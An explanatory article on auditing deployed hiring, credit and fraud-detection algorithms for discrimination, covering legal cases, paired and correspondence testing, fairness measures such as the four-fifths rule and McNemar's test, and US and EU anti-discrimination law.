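# Auditing deployed algorithms for discrimination, and the limits of testing inputs and outputs

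## What a discrimination audit of a working system is

A discrimination audit of an algorithm tests whether software that helps make decisions about people gives worse results to members of a legally protected group, such as women, older workers or an ethnic minority. Regulators, journalists and academics carry out these audits, and some companies pay for audits of their own software. Outsiders can seldom read the program itself, so they compare what goes into the system with what comes out, using methods that social scientists and civil rights groups developed from the 1950s onwards to test landlords and, later, employers and car dealers.

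Two applications from one job seeker show the idea at its simplest. A woman over 55 applied to teach English online for iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States for students in China. She gave her real date of birth, and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later, the trade news site HR Dive reported, she reapplied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, sued in May 2022, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed the software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that more than 200 applicants were turned away. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled for $365,000.

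Two applications were enough to expose the alleged rule because it was so crude. The software simply collected applicants' dates of birth and applied a cut-off, as the law firm Seyfarth notes in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), though many press reports called this the first case of AI discrimination in hiring. A program that ranks applicants on hundreds of details will rarely be this easy to expose. An applicant ranked near the bottom receives a rejection and never sees anyone else's result, and her rejection alone does not show whether the system disadvantages people of her age.

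A federal court in California is considering a much larger version of that question. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him on all three grounds, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says the software shut him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him, as Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*. By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age discrimination part of the case. Workday told the court that it "made none of the decisions" at issue. It described three separate features that two companies had built and trained on different data, and said each customer switches them on and configures them for itself. Bot Mutiny's *Workday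 Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. The hearing on whether applicants may sue as a class is due in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

### What the auditor tests, and for what

Workday's defence shows why an auditor must first decide what to test. A *decision system* is an algorithm together with the data, thresholds and people used with it to make a decision about someone. An audit of ranking software alone would miss that the same software could do little harm at an employer whose recruiters read every application, but a great deal at one that discards the lower-ranked half unread.

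An audit is based on *input-output pairs*, each consisting of one case given to the system and the result it returned. The iTutorGroup applicant had two pairs, one ending in a rejection and one in an interview. She had *black-box access*, meaning she could see inputs and outputs but not the code, the model or the training data. An auditor with *white-box access* can also inspect the code or the internals of the model.

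The law restricts unequal treatment based on *protected attributes*, such as race, sex, age and disability. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, the law professor Kim (2017) explains that deleting a protected attribute from the data achieves little, because any sufficiently rich dataset is likely to contain *proxies*, which are permitted inputs that carry information about the attribute. For example, the year someone left school indicates their age almost as well as their birth date does.

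US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and they call for different evidence. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, which is what the EEOC accused iTutorGroup of doing. *Disparate impact* means that a rule neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Kim gives the example of an employer that receives thousands of applications a month for call-centre jobs. A tool combines applicants' answers to a questionnaire with personal information from data brokers and picks the top 10 percent for further review. After some months the employer notices that the tool screens out a disproportionate number of minority applicants, and that some of the inputs bias the results for no good reason. This can happen without anyone intending it. The EEOC has recently shifted its enforcement priorities, but Seyfarth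 warns that employers still face disparate impact claims from private plaintiffs.

### From paired testers to online platforms

In the social sciences, "audit" has long meant something closer to what the iTutorGroup applicant did than to an accountant's review of a company's books. The earliest published example that Oh and Yinger (2015) could find for *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* dates from 1953 and 1954. A civil rights committee in East Manhattan sent a Black tester and then a white tester to the same estate agents with the same request for an apartment. The committee visited 27 firms and found discrimination at 22.

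Researchers later turned this into a fixed procedure. They choose and train the testers, draw a random sample of housing advertisements, and assign both members of each pair an income and a household that qualify them for the advertised home. The two visit the agent a short time apart, and each writes down what happened without talking to the other. If the agent treats them differently, the cause is either chance or discrimination, provided the pair match in everything else the agent might notice.

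In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development applied the procedure nationally, with 3,264 audits in 40 metropolitan areas. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets*, Wienk, Reid and colleagues (1979) used an index of housing availability to estimate discrimination against Black testers at 27 percent in the rental market and 15 percent in the sales market. They calculated that if 27 percent of rental agents discriminate, a Black renter who visits four agents has about a 72 percent chance of meeting at least one who does (1 − 0.73⁴). A single pair of visits proves little, because agents volunteered more apartments to the white tester in 42 percent of pairs but to the Black tester in 18 percent. The evidence of discrimination is the gap between those two figures. The US Supreme Court upheld the use of testers to enforce fair housing law in 1982.

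The law professor Ian Ayres applied the method to car dealerships. *Further Evidence of Discrimination in New Car Negotiations* (Ayres, 1995) recounts his 1991 test in Chicago, where dealers asked white women for markups 40 percent higher than those they asked of white men. They asked Black men for more than twice the white men's markup and Black women for more than three times. In a larger study, described in Ayres and Siegelman's *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, 38 testers bargained for 306 cars at 153 dealerships. To make the testers alike, the study used people between 28 and 32 who wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script that fixed the size of their counteroffers. None of them knew that the study was about discrimination. Dealers' final offers would have earned the dealers an average profit of $564 from white men, $656 from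 white women, $975 from Black women and $1,665 from Black men.

The two studies agree that dealers quoted Black buyers more than white men, but they disagree about whether Black men or Black women fared worst. The larger study's testers included five Black men and eight Black women, so its ranking of the two groups may partly reflect the individuals. Testing in person always has this weakness, because researchers cannot randomly assign race to people and no two people are alike in everything else. Written applications avoid the problem because a researcher can submit the same application under names that suggest different races. This kind of test suits software that receives only what someone types into a form particularly well.

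By the early 2010s researchers were testing automated systems in a similar way. A 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, included in Head and Metaxa's course slides *AI Auditing*, found that Google's advertisements were 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name searched sounded Black. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed a general programme for auditing online platforms. They recognised that a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among thousands of landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an audit of a search engine used by nearly everyone in a country investigates a single company, which has strong reasons to resist.

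### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways of auditing a platform, which differ in where the auditor stands and who supplies the inputs.

| Design | What the auditor does | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program | The criteria and weights that programmers wrote down | What the program does once it meets real data |
| Non-invasive user audit | Asks users about their results, or collects those results with their consent | What happens in ordinary use | The cause of any difference, and any group too scarce in the sample |
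| Scraping audit | Sends a platform repeated automated requests and stores the replies | Publicly available results in bulk | The cause of any difference, and what the platform shows only to particular users |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users with invented traits | The effect of a trait that the auditor varies | Behaviour of real users that the invented ones do not reproduce |
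| Crowdsourced or collaborative audit | Has paid or volunteer testers carry out set tasks | The effect of a varied trait, with real people at the keyboard | Whatever lies outside the tasks, and often scale, because testers cost money |

The code audit has the longest regulatory history. In the 1970s travel agents across the US used SABRE, a reservation system run by American Airlines, which arranged the display to favour its own flights. In response, US regulators in 1984 required the operators of such systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria ordered the list and how much weight each one carried. Sandvig and colleagues doubt that this remedy would work for a modern platform, because a disclosed algorithm will not contain a line instructing the computer to discriminate by race. The alleged iTutorGroup rule came close to such a line, so it is a poor guide to other cases. When a system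 has learned its rule from data, the source code shows the learning method but not the rule, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountable Algorithms*.

Sandvig and colleagues considered the crowdsourced design the most promising, largely for legal reasons. As they read US computer crime law in 2014, using a script to pose as a user risked breaking it, whereas paying a person to do the same thing probably did not. The two designs are nearly the same as methods of detecting discrimination.

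### Choosing the inputs or observing real decisions

When judging evidence, whether an audit is experimental or observational matters more than which of the five designs it uses. In an *experiment*, the auditor chooses the inputs, such as two applications that differ only in a name or two accounts that differ only in the user's stated sex. In an *observational* audit, the inputs come from real people, and the auditor examines what the system decided about them. Sock puppet audits are experiments, and so are crowdsourced audits when the auditor assigns the trait under test. Non-invasive user audits are observational. Scraping audits usually are too. For example, an auditor who scrapes a recruitment site's ranking of real candidates chooses the search but not the candidates.

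Suppose that a screening program rejects everyone with a gap of more than two years in their employment and accepts everyone else. Of 100 women who apply, 30 have such a gap; of 100 men, 10 do. An experimenter who submits pairs of identical histories, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, will find no difference, however many pairs she sends, because the program ignores the name. An analyst with the records of the 200 real applicants will find that the program accepted 70 percent of the women and 90 percent of the men. Both results are correct, because the experiment tests only for disparate treatment, while the records show that women are disadvantaged through a proxy, the employment gap. Whether that disadvantage amounts to disparate impact depends on whether the employer can justify the rule.

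Observation alone cannot show what caused a disparity. From just the 70 and 90 percent figures, the analyst could not have told whether the program was reacting to sex, to employment gaps or to some difference in qualifications that would justify the result. An experiment can isolate the cause because the auditor holds everything else fixed. But its applicants are fictitious, so it cannot by itself show how many real people the system has turned away.

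### Why testing before release is not enough

A developer can run both kinds of test before anyone uses the system. Kroll and colleagues argue that the most powerful safeguards are those designers build in from the start. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. Head and Metaxa note that it requires developers to have high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, assessed before deployment, whereas the United States still relies on outside auditors afterwards.

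Kim replies to Kroll and colleagues that much of the bias comes from outside the code. Suppose a hiring model learns to predict supervisors' ratings of employees. If the supervisors underrate women, the model will learn to do the same, and a developer who checks it against past ratings will find it accurate because those ratings contain the same bias. To detect the pattern, someone has to collect and compare the outcomes for actual applicants.

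Another reason is that the decision system does not fully exist before release. Workday says its customers decide which features to switch on and how to configure them, and more than 11,500 organisations use its software. No test before release could have covered all the resulting combinations of settings, recruiters and applicants. Some systems also keep learning in use, so last year's test describes a rule that no longer applies.

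Kroll and colleagues object that comparing inputs with outputs reveals very little about why a system treats people differently. Kim concedes the point, and an employer who knows only that a gap exists does not yet know what to fix. An audit is still worth doing, but if it finds a gap, the employer needs to investigate further to learn the cause.

Whatever method auditors use, they observe the system on only a tiny share of the inputs it could receive, and those inputs may not be the ones that matter most for policy.

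## Choosing the measure of discrimination

The screening program that rejects anyone with a long employment gap accepted 70 of 100 women and 90 of 100 men. An auditor could report that as a difference of 20 percentage points or as a ratio of 0.78. If she sent matched applications instead, the program would treat both applications in each pair the same way. If she traced the 40 people it rejected, she might find that most of the women could have done the job and most of the men could not. All these findings can be true at once because each measures something different.

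The auditor therefore has to choose her question before she gathers any data, because the choice determines what she must collect. To compare acceptance rates, she needs only each person's group and the decision. To compare mistakes, she also needs to know who was qualified, which she may not learn for months, if ever. Choosing early also stops her from picking whichever measure gives the result she wants. Six measures applied to five groups give 30 comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone will make one or two of them look significant on average, even if the system treats everyone alike. A company that chooses after seeing the results can publish only the measure it passes.

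### The measures and their formulas

In the table, group 1 has the higher selection rate, s₁, and group 2 is the group of concern. A system "flags" someone when it predicts that the person has the trait its developers want to find, such as fraud, disease or the ability to do a job.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (s) | People who receive the favourable decision ÷ everyone in the group | How often does this group succeed? |
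| Difference in selection rates | s₁ − s₂ | How many more people in every hundred lose out in group 2? |
| Impact ratio | s₂ ÷ s₁ | How do group 2's chances compare with group 1's? |
| False positive rate gap | Flagged people without the trait ÷ all people without it, compared between groups | Does the system wrongly flag one group more often? |
| False negative rate gap | Unflagged people with the trait ÷ all people with it, compared between groups | Does the system miss more people in one group? |
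| Calibration | Of the people with score x, the share who have the trait, which should equal x in every group | Does a score mean the same for everyone? |
| Share of matched cases decided differently | Pairs with two different decisions ÷ all pairs | Does changing the signal of group change the decision? |

The difference and the ratio can give opposite impressions of the same data. An employer that hires 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women has a difference of one percentage point but an impact ratio of 0.5. A benefits office that clears 99 percent of one group's claims and 95 percent of another's has an impact ratio of 0.96, although it investigates the second group five times as often. When the unfavourable decision is rare, an auditor should also compare how often each group receives it.

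Error rates are easy to misread because a "positive" can be good or bad for the person being assessed. A hiring tool flags people likely to do the job well, so its false negatives are the capable applicants it rejects. A fraud detector's false positives are the honest claimants it sends for investigation. An audit report should describe the people each type of error harms.

Auditors should also be careful in interpreting the share of matched pairs decided differently. Agents in the 1977 housing study treated 60 percent of pairs differently, but much of that was due to chance. Only the 24-point gap between the share of pairs favouring one group and the share favouring the other was evidence of discrimination. Software that always returns the same result for the same input has no such noise, so the auditor can attribute every changed decision to the details she altered. She should still report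 separately how often each group was favoured, because a system that favours men in 5 percent of pairs and women in another 5 percent uses sex in its decisions but does not disadvantage women overall.

### The US test for adverse impact

The best-known numerical standard is the *four-fifths rule* in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the text the EEOC (2024) applies, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. Auditors usually add a test of statistical significance. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) count a result as adverse impact only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and the z-statistic is at least 1.96. If two groups had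 the same probability of selection, a z-statistic at least that far from zero in either direction would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time.

Suppose an employer selects 300 of 500 applicants from one group and 135 of 300 from another.

1. The selection rates are 300 ÷ 500 = 0.60 and 135 ÷ 300 = 0.45.
2. The impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8.
3. The pooled selection rate, which ignores group, is p = (300 + 135) ÷ (500 + 300) = 0.544.
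4. The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce at that pooled rate, is √[p(1 − p)(1/500 + 1/300)] = 0.0364.
5. The z statistic is the observed gap divided by the standard error: (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ 0.0364 = 4.1.

The result fails both parts of the test. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 20,000 trials.

Suppose a smaller employer selects 30 of 50 applicants from the first group and 9 of 20 from the second. The selection rates are still 0.60 and 0.45 and the ratio is still 0.75, but the standard error rises to 0.131 and z falls to 1.1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. Selecting one more person from the second group would have raised the ratio to 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold, whereas the larger employer would have had to select nine more to reach 0.8.

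Statistical significance is not enough by itself either. If a national employer selects 50,000 of 100,000 men and 49,000 of 100,000 women, z is 4.5, higher than in the first example, but the impact ratio is 0.98. The gap is almost certainly real, though a woman's chance of selection is only one percentage point lower than a man's. Because z tests only whether a gap is larger than chance would readily produce, the ratio is needed to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter (practical significance).

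The guidelines allow more judgment than the two cut-offs suggest, and they do not specify the z-test or the value 1.96. Agencies may find adverse impact even when the ratio is above four-fifths if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying. They may excuse a ratio below four-fifths if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has made a group's applicants unrepresentative. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies can consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records, agencies can infer adverse impact when the group is also underrepresented in the job. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age or disability, so the four-fifths rule does not formally apply to claims like that of the older applicants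 in the Workday case.

An auditor must also decide whether to calculate the ratio for each job or for all jobs together. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply for each of two jobs. Software recommends 80 from each group for the first job, but 50 white and 35 Black applicants for the second. For the second job, the impact ratio is 0.70 and z is 2.1, so the software fails. If the auditor pools the jobs, the software has recommended 130 of 200 white applicants and 115 of 200 Black applicants. The ratio is then 0.88, and the software passes.

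Pooling applications across positions hid adverse impact in the software of pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's own researchers had also pooled the applications and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, the method in US guidelines. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6 percent showed adverse impact against them. With hundreds of tests, some will fail by chance, and a standard correction for this lowered the figure to 10.6 percent. About 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants went to positions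 that showed adverse impact against them.

Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model it produced, so the finding is also evidence against relying on a developer's own checks. The finding's main weakness is that about 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race, and those who disclosed their race may differ from the rest.

### Why error rates and calibration conflict

Selection rates do not measure whether the system's predictions were correct. An auditor could also require equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, and results that mean the same in every group, but no imperfect system can meet all three requirements when the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people who have the trait.

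The table shows a fraud detector that examines 1,000 claims from each of two groups. In group A, 200 claims are fraudulent, and in group B, 100 are.

| | Group A | Group B with A's error rates | Group B with flags as reliable as A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
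| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 4.4% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 47% | 67% |

When the detector makes errors at the same rate in both groups, two thirds of its flags are correct in group A but fewer than half in group B. An investigator who trusts every flag equally will bother too many honest people in group B. In the last column, the flags are equally reliable, but an honest claimant in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. No adjustment can fix both problems. To flag 10 percent of group B's honest claims and still have two thirds of its flags there be correct, the detector would need to catch 180 fraudulent claims, but group B has only 100.

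The general relationship, where b is the base rate and v is the share of flags that are correct, is:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same v and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the detector never flags an honest claim. In that case, v is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. But if the detector still misses some fraud, an unflagged claim is more likely to be fraudulent in group A than in group B.

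The same problem arises when a system gives each person a probability instead of a yes or no. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate b. Let x be the average score of people who have the trait and y the average score of those who do not. Then b = bx + (1 − b)y, which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = b/(1 − b). Two groups with different base rates therefore cannot have the same x and the same y, unless the system gives everyone with the trait a score of 1 and everyone else 0.

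The conflict is arithmetical, so it would remain if human investigators replaced the software. But auditors should question the base rates. If officials have investigated group A more often, the records will contain more of its fraud even if both groups cheat at the same rate. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar warning about using past arrests to predict crime.

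### Matching the measure to the decision

One system cannot satisfy every measure, so the auditor should choose among them based on how the decision affects people and what she can find out about those people afterwards.

For hiring, the impact ratio for each job is usually the best starting point. It requires only applicants' groups and the decisions, whereas error rates would require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. But the ratio doesn't account for qualifications. An employer could pass by selecting unqualified people from the disadvantaged group, and an employer that fails may have a good reason for its selection rule. A matched test can add evidence of disparate treatment, but it may also flag a system that corrects a bias. Kleinberg and colleagues describe college applicants whose teachers write weaker references for one racial group. Only an algorithm that uses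 race can learn that these students do better than their references suggest and adjust for it. That algorithm would treat matched applicants differently while reducing the harm from the biased references.

Calibration suits credit scoring, because a lender sets its terms by the risk of default and a score should represent the same risk for every borrower. But a calibrated score can still be unfair. Suppose half of a neighbourhood's residents have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the other half have a 75 percent chance. A lender that ignores what distinguishes the two halves can give everyone a score of 85 percent, which is calibrated, and reject them all under a 90 percent cut-off. An auditor should therefore also compare approval rates and ask how often the lender turns away people who would have repaid. The lender's records don't show this directly, because only people who receive a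 loan can repay it.

In fraud detection the gap in false positive rates matters most, because mistakes harm honest people, who face an investigation or lose a payment. The impact ratio is a poor guide here because most claimants pass, as the benefits office example showed. It is hard to establish who is honest because agencies investigate mainly the people they have already flagged, so the auditor also needs a random sample of unflagged claims. Even with good data, some of the gap may come from a real difference in base rates of fraud. The share of flags that are correct is much easier to obtain, but a group can have reliable flags and still suffer more false accusations, as group A does in the table.

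Medical triage reverses the priority, because the worst mistake is to send a seriously ill patient to the back of the queue. The gap in false negative rates between groups measures the disparity in that mistake directly. But a hospital could reduce the gap to zero by treating every patient as urgent, so the auditor should also report false positives. Calibration matters too if clinicians read the score as a level of risk. All three measures depend on how the hospital defines illness. If it uses past spending on care to represent need, patients who struggled to get care will look healthier than they are, and a system that misses them will appear accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues regard the choice of what to predict as one of the main ways human bias can enter an algorithm. Comparing error rates will not expose a mistake in that choice.

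### The three steps of a US disparate impact case

A measure can show that a gap exists, but a gap alone does not violate US law. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the legal problem as one of attributing the gap to its source. A hiring gap between men and women may arise because the system uses sex directly, because its developers chose an outcome or inputs that disadvantage women, or because it makes poor use of good inputs. It may also reflect differences that existed before anyone applied, such as unequal schooling.

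The courts have had to separate these causes since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a case under the statute.

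1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

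The call-centre employer's tool combines questionnaire answers with data-broker records. Minority applicants could use the tool's impact ratio at the first step. The employer would respond with evidence that high scorers perform better. The applicants might then show that the questionnaire alone identifies equally good staff with a smaller gap between groups, and that the employer refuses to switch to using it alone.

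The word "particular" affects how an auditor should collect data. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a case that rested only on the racial make-up of an Alaskan salmon cannery's workforce, because the workers had not identified which hiring practice caused it. An auditor should record results at each stage, such as the software's ranking, the recruiter's review and the interview, as well as who was hired. If an applicant can show that the elements of a process cannot be separated for analysis, the 1991 statute allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice. That exception could matter for a model that combines hundreds of inputs into one score.

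### Where the doctrine stands

The statute remains in force, but the federal government has largely stopped using it in this way. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026) reports that President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 in April 2025, directing the government to reconsider investigations based on disparate impact. The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department also rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes.

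The most far-reaching attack came on June 9, 2026, from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law. It told the EEOC that liability based on unequal results alone is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed others. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment.

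The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only to uncover practices likely to conceal intentional discrimination. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless the applicant showed otherwise. The applicant would also have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that a proposed alternative would work just as well, including on cost.

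*Griggs* conflicts with this reading because the employer lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain the Court's suspicion, but its stated reason was that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, not just the motives behind them. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends that older view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain.

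*DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) points out that the opinion does not change Title VII or stop private plaintiffs from suing. The opinion also does not affect age claims, because they fall under a different statute, and it accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer still has reason to measure its impact ratios, but adjusting results by race in response is now risky. Looking for a better predictor of job performance is safer than changing the cut-off for one group.

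The EEOC has meanwhile begun to undo its own rules. Its plans for the coming year included rescinding the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule (National Law Review, *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda*, 2026), and the proposal had gone to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In October 2026 the commission voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). In December it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026).

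Without the guidelines, the impact ratio and the z-test would still be valid calculations, but federal agencies would no longer share a threshold for interpreting them. The end of annual reporting removes a source of comparison data on companies' workforces. Those reports never contained the applicant-level decisions an auditor needs, so employers' own records will matter more.

### Indirect discrimination in EU law

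European Union law calls the equivalent concept *indirect discrimination*. The main directives cover race (2000); religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work (2000); and sex in employment (2006). They define indirect discrimination in nearly the same words, as occurring when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The organisation can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

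The directives set no numerical threshold like four-fifths. National rules may allow claimants to use statistics, but the words "would put" mean a claimant does not always have to wait until a practice has produced enough rejections to count. Once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the organisation must prove that it did not discriminate. An impact ratio of 0.75 could help raise that presumption, and a ratio of 0.85 would not rule it out.

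The requirement that the means be "necessary" is also much stricter than the reasonableness test that the Office of Legal Counsel proposes for the United States. Under the necessity requirement, an employer that rejected everyone with an employment gap of more than two years would have to explain why it could not instead test whether applicants' skills were up to date.

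## Sending matched test cases

In a *matched test*, an auditor submits cases that are identical except for a signal of the protected attribute and counts how often the decision changes. Social scientists call the written version a correspondence test. Matched tests give an outsider the most direct evidence of disparate treatment, because the auditor assigns the signals at random.

### The procedure

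Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), and most later tests follow their method.

1. Choose the decision and the outcome to record. They recorded whether an employer called or emailed to offer an interview for a sales, administrative, clerical or customer service job. That outcome is easy to count, but it leaves out job offers and pay.
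2. Write realistic base cases. They took the résumés of real job seekers from two websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced Boston schools and employers with Chicago ones, or the reverse. They also sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality before giving any of them a name.
3. Choose the signal. They picked first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other in Massachusetts birth records, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not perceive that way.
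4. Randomise. For each advertisement they usually chose two higher-quality and two lower-quality résumés, and drew one of each at random to receive a Black-sounding name. The other two received white-sounding names.
5. Submit the cases as a real applicant would. They faxed most of the résumés, and varied the fonts, layouts and cover letters so that the four did not look alike.
6. Record every response. They set up a separate voicemail line for each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality, and used the employer's message to match each call to a résumé.
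7. Compare the outcomes within each pair or advertisement.

Employers would have noticed the same résumé arriving twice, so the four résumés sent to each employer had different contents. Randomly assigning the names made the résumés in the two racial groups alike on average. An auditor testing software can often submit exactly the same text under both names.

When testing software, the auditor should also submit some cases twice without changing anything, because a language model can return different answers to identical requests. If 3 percent of identical pairs receive different decisions, a similar rate among pairs with different names is no evidence that names matter. She can also add an artificial penalty to one group's results and see whether her analysis detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this with rankings of emergency patients. They recovered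 0.48 positions of an added gap of 0.50, but could not reliably detect added gaps of 0.10 or less.

Their study also shows how easily the matching can fail. In one side experiment, rewording the instructions seemed to bias the models against Black-named applicants, with a raw effect of −0.32. But the two groups in that subset had received different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect shrank to −0.01. An auditor who analyses only part of her data has to check that the groups still match in that part.

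### Counting the pairs that differ

Suppose an auditor sends a screening program 400 pairs of applications, identical except that one has a white-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name.

| | Black-named application accepted | Black-named application rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White-named application accepted | 150 | 25 |
| White-named application rejected | 11 | 214 |

In 364 pairs, both applications received the same decision, so those pairs do not favour either group. The other 36 are *discordant pairs*. If the names had no systematic effect, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour one group as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test asks whether a split of 25 to 11 is too lopsided for fair coins. With b as the number of pairs favouring the white name and c as the number favouring the Black name, the calculation is:

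χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (14 − 1)² ÷ 36 = 4.69

The result exceeds 3.84, the usual 5 percent threshold, and chance would produce a split this uneven about 3 percent of the time. The gap in acceptance rates is 14 ÷ 400, or 3.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 6.4 points. The formula is an approximation, so when there are few discordant pairs, the auditor should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

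An auditor who ignored the pairing would miss this result. The program accepted 175 white-named and 161 Black-named applications, and the z-test for two separate groups gives only 1.0. Variation between strong and weak résumés adds noise to that test, which pairing removes. The impact ratio is 0.92, above the four-fifths threshold, but that threshold is a guide to disparate impact, and meeting it does not excuse treating identical applicants differently because of their names.

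McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor sends several pairs to each job posting, a quirk of one posting can affect them all. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent four pairs to each of 6,006 postings. To allow for this dependence, they drew 2,000 random samples of postings, keeping each posting's pairs together, and recalculated the gap for each sample.

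### What employers did

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in 2001 and 2002. Employers called back 9.65 percent of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as about eight more years of experience did. A higher-quality résumé raised the rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for those with Black-sounding names.

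Employers treated the two groups equally in 88 percent of the advertisements, but in most of those cases they called nobody back. Only 220 advertisements produced any callback. Among these, employers favoured white names in 111, favoured Black names in 46 and treated the groups equally in 63. A matched test reveals little about a decision system that rejects or accepts nearly every test case, so an auditor should pilot her base cases first.

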